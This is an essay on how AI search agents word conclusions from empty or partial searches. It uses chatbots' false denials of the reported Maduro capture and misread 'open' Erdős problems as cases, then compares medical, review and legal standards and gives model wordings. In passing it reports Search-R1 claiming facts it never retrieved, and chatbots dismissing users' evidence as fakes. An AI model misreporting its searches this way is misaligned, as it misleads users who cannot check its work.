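The magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture within hours. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." Perplexity, an AI search service, said the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Both false-premise claims were wrong. The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

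ChatGPT also suggested reasons why someone might believe the capture had happened, such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that the denials went on for most of the day. Some users showed ChatGPT screenshots of the news, and it dismissed them as fakes or rumours.

Wired called such answers "expected behavior", because a language model is not trained on anything published after its cutoff date, which was in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. The Tow Center, the journalism research centre at Columbia University that wrote the CJR article, disagrees. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that old training data was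 not what limited ChatGPT. ChatGPT could search the web, but it did so inconsistently.

Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching costs money and makes the user wait. An automated routing system chooses which tools to use based on the prompt and its context, but the companies don't publish how their routing works. If the system classifies a question as one the model can answer without searching, the model relies on its training data, so it can answer a question about this morning's news with information that is more than a year old.

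Perplexity's explanation was different but supported the same conclusion. Spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag meant that the system used less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on out-of-date material.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these accounts includes a record showing whether ChatGPT called its search tool on 3 January. By 5 January there was much more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have changed something by then. Marcus got a correct answer a couple of hours after Wired's test and supposed that OpenAI had already patched the problem. That is hard to reconcile with Levante-EMV's report that the denials lasted most of the day, unless the fix reached users gradually or the routing treated similar questions differently. The newspaper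 suggests that people on the free version were more likely to get an answer without a search.

### What the wording implied

ChatGPT denied the raid by the same reasoning Victoria used to dismiss the rumoured war with Canada, but it had no newspapers to rely on. Its memory ended in September 2024 and could not contain an event from January 2026, so the raid's absence from it was no evidence that the raid had not happened.

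An agent could still have reasonably doubted the story. The United States very rarely seizes foreign presidents, and people do ask chatbots about rumours. Suppose the agent put the chance of a capture at 10% after counting the user's question as evidence. If it had run a search with a 95% chance of finding the story if the capture had happened, and found nothing, its estimate would have dropped to about 0.6%, and a denial would have been fair. Without a search, the estimate stays at 10%, which is far too high to justify saying "That didn't happen". A search would have taken little effort and was nearly certain to settle the matter, so the agent's doubt was a good reason to run one.

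Perplexity's wording makes this worse. "Not supported by credible reporting or official records" sounds as if Perplexity had checked both. A reader would take it as a not-found report from a careful search, with a false-premise claim based on that report, when the search had been cut short or had relied on old material.

The reply did contain a clue, since it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which CJR concedes was technically accurate. But the user was asking about January 2026. Under Min and colleagues' rule for complete sources, even a perfect record of 2025 could not justify a "no" about 2026.

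Both chatbots also told users where their mistaken belief had probably come from, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. An agent that has traced a hoax can say so, but one that has only failed to confirm a story doesn't know why the user believes it. The Tow Center worries that such replies persuade people that someone has manipulated them. A screenshot can be fake, but the sensible response is to look for the article it shows.

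Even a completed search would support "no credible reporting" only for the outlets the product can read. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), analysed every web address cited in 12,600 answers. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in almost none. Stanford HAI attributes the gap mainly to licensing deals and to rules about which programs may collect a site's pages.

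Wired advised users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. CJR objects that users can neither see nor control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches, and calls the failure a product defect. The companies' descriptions support that charge to different degrees. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", which doesn't rule out a bad choice. Perplexity advertises that its content comes from the web "in real time", and an answer that stops in late 2025 doesn't fit that description.

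### What "open" meant on a list of problems

The second case began with a successful search. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven more. Bloom objected at once, according to the technology news site The Decoder. "Open" on his site meant that he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil's post disappeared, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

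According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT for literature searches when he gave it one of the problems and it pointed him to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that such searches are where AI can help mathematics soonest.

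The trouble came from reading Bloom's label "open" in its usual mathematical sense, as a claim that nobody had solved the problem. On Bloom's list, it meant that Bloom, who was well informed, didn't know of a solution. That is even weaker evidence than a report of a failed search, because it doesn't tell a reader how hard anyone had looked. "Found solutions" was also ambiguous, because it could mean finding a proof in the literature or working one out.

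By December 2025, the open problems on the site carried a disclaimer that the site's owner might not know all of the literature, and advice to search before putting much effort into a solution. An agent that reads only the word "open" in a search snippet would miss the disclaimer and could easily tell a user that no one knows the answer.

### Seven hundred problems marked open

Two months after the OpenAI episode, a team led by Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia checked its own answers, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed. The team mainly aimed to solve problems, but it also tested how far the "open" label could be trusted.

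| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Marked open in early December 2025 | 700 |
| Aletheia rated its own answer as possibly correct | 212 |
| The mathematicians reached a definite verdict | 200 |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 |
| The answer addressed the problem as intended | 13 |
| Someone had already published a solution | 9 |
| The solution seemed to be new | 4 |

In five of the nine cases, Aletheia itself identified the published solution. In the other four, it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. So half of the eight problems that Aletheia solved at least partly by its own reasoning already had a published solution.

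The nine cases in the table show that at least 1.3% of the 700 "open" labels were out of date. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the remaining problems as thoroughly. However, the table's rate of nine in thirteen can't be applied to "open" problems in general. The researchers searched thoroughly for earlier work only where Aletheia had produced a promising answer, and a problem that an AI agent can solve in a week is more likely than most to have been easy for somebody else.

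Feng and colleagues report that the longest and most laborious step was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question. At one point they counted nine apparently new solutions rather than four. The number fell as they investigated further, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Every reduction came from sorting out the literature rather than from an error in a proof.

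### Why the earlier solutions were hard to find

The examples in the study match the four stages at which a search can fail. A search can find a solution only if someone recorded it. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that mathematicians had also discovered the remaining "new" results years ago but never published them because they didn't consider them important enough.

The record also has to be in the index. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they were scattered until an institute in Hungary collected scans of many of them. A scan is of little use to a search tool that can't read its text, and old formulas are especially hard for software to read.

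Retrieval is harder still when the solution doesn't mention the problem. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089, but its authors apparently didn't realise it answered a question of Erdős's. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. A query containing "Erdős" and the usual description of the problem would have little in common with either text.

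Finally, the searcher has to recognise the solution on seeing it. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 test to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone could know both questions and not notice that they are nearly the same. A solution can also be hard to recognise when two papers use one term in different senses or different terms for one idea.

These are common features of mathematical writing, so repeating the search with slightly different words wouldn't help much. Asking a specialist often helps, because they may remember the remark in the 1981 paper without needing the right search terms.

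### Checking that an AI proof is new

Anyone who announces a new proof is also claiming that no earlier proof exists. Software can confirm that a proof is correct. For example, a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. But as Feng and colleagues point out, formal checking can't help establish whether someone else proved the result first.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for problem 333 on Bloom's site. He wrote that, as far as he and his collaborator knew, no human had solved it before. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice and asked the other members to put more effort into searching the literature.

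By 4 January 2026 he and his collaborator, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. According to Quanta Magazine, this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Tao described the solution as more or less the AI's own work, after some feedback on a first attempt. He said only that "to the best of our knowledge" the literature didn't contain the result, and noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. He also recalled that most earlier AI solutions had later turned up in the literature. That track record is a reason to start by thinking it fairly likely that an earlier proof exists, and to require a better search before announcing that none does.

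Tao also started a wiki to record what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports some of the wiki's warnings. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones have never had serious attention. A problem may therefore have stayed open for fifty years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Literature reviews may also be incomplete, and several "solved" problems had published solutions that someone noticed only later.

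The wiki's history also shows why it is important to record how the AI helped. According to the count Scientific American took from Tao's page, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, but mostly by searching the literature. The total alone would give the impression of 100 new proofs.

Even the line between open and solved can be unclear. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), Bloom called the status on the wiki a summary that is sometimes rather arbitrary. For example, someone may prove a statement for all sufficiently large numbers, which leaves a finite calculation that nobody has done. Bloom considers it partly a matter of taste whether to call such a problem solved. An agent that reports only the status would leave out the most useful information, which is what remains to be done.

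Checkers also have to distinguish a new result from a new argument. People announced the AI solution to problem 281 as new, then found an earlier solution. The two proofs are different, so the AI's argument may well have been original even though the theorem was already known.

A language model may reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it, a risk that is rarely as great with human authors. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure that it hadn't copied the four rediscovered proofs directly from published ones, but this check can't rule out that it absorbed the ideas during training. If a model produces a proof quickly, the speed is a small hint that a source may exist, even when a search finds none.

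### Problems that specialists already know well

Checking that a problem is still open is easier when many people would have noticed an earlier solution. In August 2026 Bloom and the research organisation Epoch AI used this advantage to build a benchmark. Bloom picked the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). These became 68 conjectures for AI systems to prove or disprove in Lean. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and most have had a great deal of attention in recent decades.

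The label "open" is much better evidence that no solution has been published when the problem is famous than when it is obscure. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that someone has published a solution to a given problem. If Bloom and his site's users would know of such a solution only half the time, their not knowing of one lowers the chance to about 11%. If specialists have worked on the problem for decades and would know 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.2%. This is why problem 333 needed a library search, while a solution to a celebrated conjecture would have been hard to overlook.

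Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the choice of problems. It argues that because no solution to any of them was known in August 2026, a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned one. This goes slightly too far, because "not known" again means not known to the people who checked. A model can learn a solution from a paper whose relevance nobody has noticed, as with Hall's example from 1947. The problems' fame makes this unlikely for any one of them, but not impossible.

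In the benchmark, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. Adamczewski and Bloom don't claim that the five solutions contain important new ideas. They write that a small change in a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to distinguish a significant idea from repackaged work.

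On some problems, Astra's repeated attempts varied enough to be weak evidence against copying, since a model reciting one forgotten paper would probably have given the same argument every time. Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six. Its four proofs for problem 126 also included three distinct arguments. The two disproofs for problem 1 were essentially the same, so they don't provide this evidence.

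OpenAI took a more direct approach in May 2026, after one of its internal models found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. It published the solution with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to a top journal without hesitation. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture was true, so an earlier counterexample would have been big news in the field. The fact that none of the nine remembered one was therefore strong evidence that the result was new, much stronger than finding nothing in a search for the title of problem 333 would have been.

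### Why these cases don't give a rate

The Maduro denials show that a chatbot with a search tool can deny a widely reported event, and the Erdős episode shows that experts can mistake a record of what one person knows for a statement about all of mathematics. Neither case shows how often these errors happen.

In Wired's test, two of the four chatbots that Marcus names gave a false denial. Even if those four answers were a random sample, they would be compatible with any failure rate from about 7% to 93%. They were not a random sample. The question concerned an extraordinary event in its first hours, when old training data was most misleading, and the story spread because the answers were so wrong. When Republic World (2026) later put the same set of questions about Maduro's capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, most answered accurately.

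Mathematics has the opposite bias. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", so the public knows how many problems were solved but not how many attempts were made. Their benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance and reports every result, so two successes in 68 is a real success rate, at least for those problems and that budget. Feng and colleagues also published the 137 wrong answers alongside the 13 useful ones.

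For news, the Stanford audit comes closer to this kind of count because it covers thousands of answers. It also found errors that reporters would probably have missed. One chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. A BBC Hindi article gave the share as 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

Errors that nobody notices are the hardest to count. Newspaper front pages showed that ChatGPT was wrong about Maduro, and a dozen mathematicians could correct Weil. But if an agent tells a student that Maren Holtby never wrote a second quartet, the student will most likely believe it, and the error will go unreported.

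## How to word each conclusion

A student who asks about Maren Holtby's second quartet can't know which pages the agent opened, or whether the catalogue it searched was complete, unless the agent tells her. Companies that build chatbots give them some instructions for reporting a failed search, and medicine, systematic reviewing and the courts have older rules for this.

### What developers ask of their models

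Anthropic's *System prompts* includes the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model dated 29 September 2025. That prompt tells Claude not to be overconfident about "the validity of search results or lack thereof", to present what it found evenhandedly, and to leave the user free to look further. It also tells Claude to be especially careful to search when someone asks about a death, an election or another event that either happened or didn't. Claude was right about Maduro's capture, which was such an event, though this instruction may not be the reason.

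The sentence about overconfidence is missing from a later prompt, dated 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), but this doesn't show that Anthropic dropped it. According to the current index page of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts for current models apply to some chats with web search turned off, and Anthropic doesn't publish the versions with search turned on. The published prompts therefore have the wrong scope for a question about search. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5.1 as describing separate, unpublished blocks of web-search guidelines, but a model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence.

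The clearest distinction in the Opus 5 prompt is in a rule about over-the-counter medicine for children. If Claude can't find the product's label, it must not give a dose from memory and should point the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. If Claude has the label and it gives no dose for a child of that age or weight, Claude tells the parent so. Claude can report that the label gives no such dose only after reading it, because otherwise the dose may well be printed on the box the parent is holding.

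Other instructions cover parts of the problem:

- The prompt of 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to point out any name, figure or fact that it can't verify, and to admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer.
- Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* tells Claude to run a search of its own tools before telling a user that it lacks some capability. A "no" is easier to justify there than on the web, provided that the search covers every tool Claude could load.
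- An unofficial and unconfirmed copy of another prompt, *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt*, has Claude tell the user that the answer "cannot be found in the search results". The last four words matter, because "the answer cannot be found" alone would be a no-answer claim.

OpenAI's instructions are more general. The 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2026), lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, places "Express uncertainty" among the spec's guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override.

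The first version of the spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. When an agent's search finds nothing, "I didn't find a date" counts as no answer, but "there is no known date" is a confident answer and ranks last if someone has published the date.

### How medicine words a negative result

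In a 1995 *BMJ* note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Many trials are too small to detect a difference that would matter to patients, so such a result often leaves open whether one exists.

In an invented trial, 39 of 50 patients recover with a drug and 39 of 50 recover without it. The recovery rates are the same, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 16 percentage points worse with the drug to 16 points better. If 3,900 of 5,000 patients recover in each group, the interval shrinks to 1.6 points either way. A doctor could describe both results as "no evidence of an effect", but only the larger trial provides evidence that the effect is small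 or absent.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, warns reviewers in its handbook against confusing "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect". The GRADE working group, which develops a widely used scale for rating the certainty of evidence, recommended standard wordings in 2020. Here they are for a drug that seems not to affect recovery.

| Certainty of the evidence | Wording |
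|---|---|
| High | The drug results in little to no difference in recovery |
| Moderate | The drug probably results in little to no difference in recovery |
| Low | The drug may result in little to no difference in recovery |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on recovery |

A reader who knows the scale can tell the quality of the evidence from the verb. Even the wording in the top row is weaker than "no difference", because no trial can rule out a tiny one. In the bottom row, the subject of the sentence is the evidence rather than the drug. Similarly, a not-found report describes the search and makes no claim about the quartet.

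### What reviewers and officials must disclose

A systematic review depends on its search, so reviewers report that search in detail. Under PRISMA-S, a 16-item checklist from 2021, they should name every database and the platform they used to search it, copy out each search strategy exactly as they ran it, and give the date of the last search. They should also state any limits, such as English-language papers only, and describe less formal methods, such as browsing websites or writing to experts. A librarian can then spot a missing database or synonym, or run the search again.

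American courts ask for less detail about the search, but they restrict what it can prove. Under Rule 803(10) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use testimony or a certificate that "a diligent search failed to disclose a public record" to prove that the record doesn't exist. The party can also use it to prove that something never happened, but the rule allows this further inference only if a public office regularly kept records of such things.

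A companion provision, Rule 44(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, covers a written statement that a diligent search of designated records found no entry of a specified kind. The official has to say which records they searched and what they searched for. In *United States v. Yakobov* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a certificate that a man had no licence to deal in firearms, because the search it described used misspelled versions of his name. A certificate that said only that the official had searched diligently would have hidden the mistake.

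Since 2013, a prosecutor who plans to use such a certificate in a criminal trial has had to notify the defendant, who can require the official to testify by objecting. The nearest equivalent for a search agent is a log of queries and pages that the user can open.

### How readers take "no evidence"

On 24 April 2020 the World Health Organization wrote that there was currently no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. Many readers took this to mean that recovery gave no immunity. The next day the WHO clarified that it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that gave some protection. In its first statement, it had reported only what researchers had established, without adding what they expected.

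Experiments suggest that people reason better about missing evidence when they know how hard someone looked. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn (2004) showed people short dialogues in which a speaker argued that a drug had no side effects because experiments had found none. People found the argument more convincing when the speaker cited fifty experiments rather than one. So if the agent describes its search, many readers can use that information sensibly.

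*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This favours "I didn't find" over "no record could be located", but only indirectly, because the experiment tested uncertain answers rather than reports of an empty search. Oaksford and Hahn's dialogues didn't involve an AI agent.

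### A not-found report

The wordings below imagine different findings about Holtby, and all the sources in them are as fictional as she is. If the agent found nothing useful, it could write:

> I didn't find a premiere date for Holtby's second quartet. On 7 October 2026 I searched the web in English and read a short biography and a festival's partial list of her chamber music. I didn't search in Czech, and newspapers from the period may not be online.

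This wording borrows from the legal rules by stating what the agent looked for and where, and from PRISMA-S by giving the date and the language. The agent should also name gaps specific to its search. "My results may be incomplete" is true of every search and doesn't help the student decide what to do next, but if she learns that nobody has searched in Czech, she can try that.

The number of queries is less useful, since similar queries may add little to the first. The report should include failures that could have affected the result, such as finding a catalogue online but being unable to open it. If the search service supplied a stored copy of a page, the date of that copy matters more than the date of the search.

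An agent can also misreport its own search, as Search-R1 did when it claimed to have found facts that weren't in any passage it had retrieved. A program could fill in the queries, pages and errors from the tool's log, so that the agent writes only the explanation. The agent should write "I found no record of a premiere in these two sources" rather than "there is no record of a premiere", because it hasn't checked every record.

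### A no-such-entity claim

To deny that the quartet exists, the agent needs a complete source and a sentence no broader than that source:

> Holtby published no second string quartet before 2020. The 2019 catalogue of her works lists everything she published up to the end of that year, and it has only one quartet.

Shortening the first sentence to "Holtby never wrote a second quartet" would extend the claim to unpublished manuscripts, which this catalogue leaves out. A catalogue of her private papers might show whether she left a second quartet in manuscript.

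Before making the claim, the agent could write down the scopes of the question and the source, as in Min and colleagues' certificate, and compare them. It should also check that it read the whole catalogue, not a truncated copy, and that no entry, such as "Four Nocturnes for Strings", could be the quartet under another title.

### A false-premise claim

When a source contradicts the question, the agent should cite it and then give whatever help the source allows:

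> The premiere was in Prague, not Vienna. A review in a Prague newspaper of 14 March 1968 describes the first performance, held there the evening before.

The student had the wrong city, but the agent still gave her the date she asked for, 13 March 1968. If it had said only that "the quartet did not premiere in Vienna", it would have left out that date. The agent also doesn't need to suggest that a hoax misled her, as two chatbots suggested to people who asked about Maduro.

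An agent should use weaker verbs when its sources are weaker. If its only source is a letter in which Holtby tells her publisher she has given up on a second quartet, the agent can write, "In a 1971 letter, Holtby said she had given up on the piece, so she may never have finished it."

### A no-answer claim

"There is no known date" leaves out who doesn't know it. If the agent names the person or work that established that the date is unknown, it also has to choose between the different meanings of "no answer".

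| What the agent found | Wording |
|---|---|
| A scholar read Holtby's papers and concluded that the date is lost | "The date is lost, according to Ilse Brandt, who catalogued Holtby's papers in 2015." |
| The editors of a catalogue checked the printed sources | "The editors of the 2019 catalogue found no published date. Holtby's family may still have the programme." |
| A detailed history describes several early performances | "It depends what you count. The players ran through it for friends in March 1968, broadcast two movements in June and performed the revised work in 1969." |

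If the agent has none of these, it should report only that it did not find the thing. It should be equally careful with labels on other people's lists. For the Erdős problems whose solutions GPT-5 found in the literature, "Bloom's website lists this problem as open, as of 3 October 2025" would have been accurate, but "nobody has solved this problem" was false.

### When "probably not" is justified

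The AI can also say that the quartet probably doesn't exist because a search like this would normally find it. This claim is weaker than "it doesn't exist" but stronger than "I didn't find it", so it requires an estimate of the detection probability d and a reasonable idea of how likely the quartet was to exist before the search.

The cutoff for "probably" is partly a choice. The table uses the formula for failed searches and sets the cutoff at a 20% remaining chance that the quartet exists. The last column shows how much better a search must be to bring that chance down to 1%, which is closer to what is needed to say flatly that the quartet does not exist.

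| Belief before the search | d needed for "probably not" | d needed for a flat "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.990 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.996 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The earlier four-stage search had a d of 0.479, which is below the lowest of these figures. An agent without an estimate of d can't use this wording.

One cheap way to get a rough estimate is to look for things that the agent already knows exist. Say the biography names ten of Holtby's other chamber works, and nine of them are in the national library's catalogue. That suggests a d of about 0.9, which would lower a belief of 50% to about 9%. The agent could then write:

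> There probably isn't a second quartet. The national library's catalogue has nine of the ten other chamber works in Holtby's biography, but no second quartet.

Ten works are a small sample, and works in a biography are likely better known than the missing quartet, so the true d may be lower. The wording lets the student judge this. It also has to change if she knows something the agent doesn't. For example, if she once heard the quartet at a concert, the agent should drop "probably" and ask where she heard it.

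Readers differ a good deal in how they understand terms like "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested the likelihood terms in the United Nations' climate reports and found that people often took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the reports' definition. Putting the numerical range beside the term helped. An agent can do the same when it has a measured figure, but a made-up percentage would make a guess look like a measurement.

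### Short replies and flat denials

Someone who asks a chatbot for a date doesn't want a long account of how it searched, and developers don't want chatbots to give one. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to keep disclaimers and caveats brief, and tells Fable 5.1 to state the answer in one or two sentences after its last tool call. Each of the wordings fits within that limit.

| Conclusion | One-sentence version |
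|---|---|
| Not-found report | "I found no premiere date in Holtby's short biography or the festival's partial list." |
| No-such-entity claim | "She hadn't published one by the end of 2019, according to the complete catalogue of her published works." |
| False-premise claim | "It premiered in Prague on 13 March 1968, not in Vienna, according to a newspaper review." |
| No-answer claim | "The date is lost, according to the scholar who catalogued her papers." |
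| Probably not | "Probably not, since the library has nine of her ten other chamber works but no second quartet." |

These versions keep the source and leave out most of the search history, which the product can put behind a link. They are about as long as a generic hedge such as "I may have missed something, so please check other sources", but far more informative. If a chatbot attaches the same hedge to every reply, users can't tell a weak search from a strong one and will probably learn to skip the hedge.

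Some conclusions should have no caveat, such as "Tigers don't lay eggs". An airline's complete timetable is enough to say whether it flies from Vancouver to Toulouse. Likewise, if a service needs an approval before it can go live, and the complete record of approvals has none for it, the right reply is "No, it can't go live".

When a mistake could do serious harm, the agent should make the claim narrower rather than vaguer. An agent that has read the whole contraindications section of a drug label can tell a patient, "No, the label doesn't list asthma as a contraindication." That doesn't establish that the drug is safe for her, because the label doesn't cover everything about her health. A vague answer like "It should be fine, but I can't be certain" would be worse, because it hides what the agent has checked and implies a conclusion that the label doesn't support.
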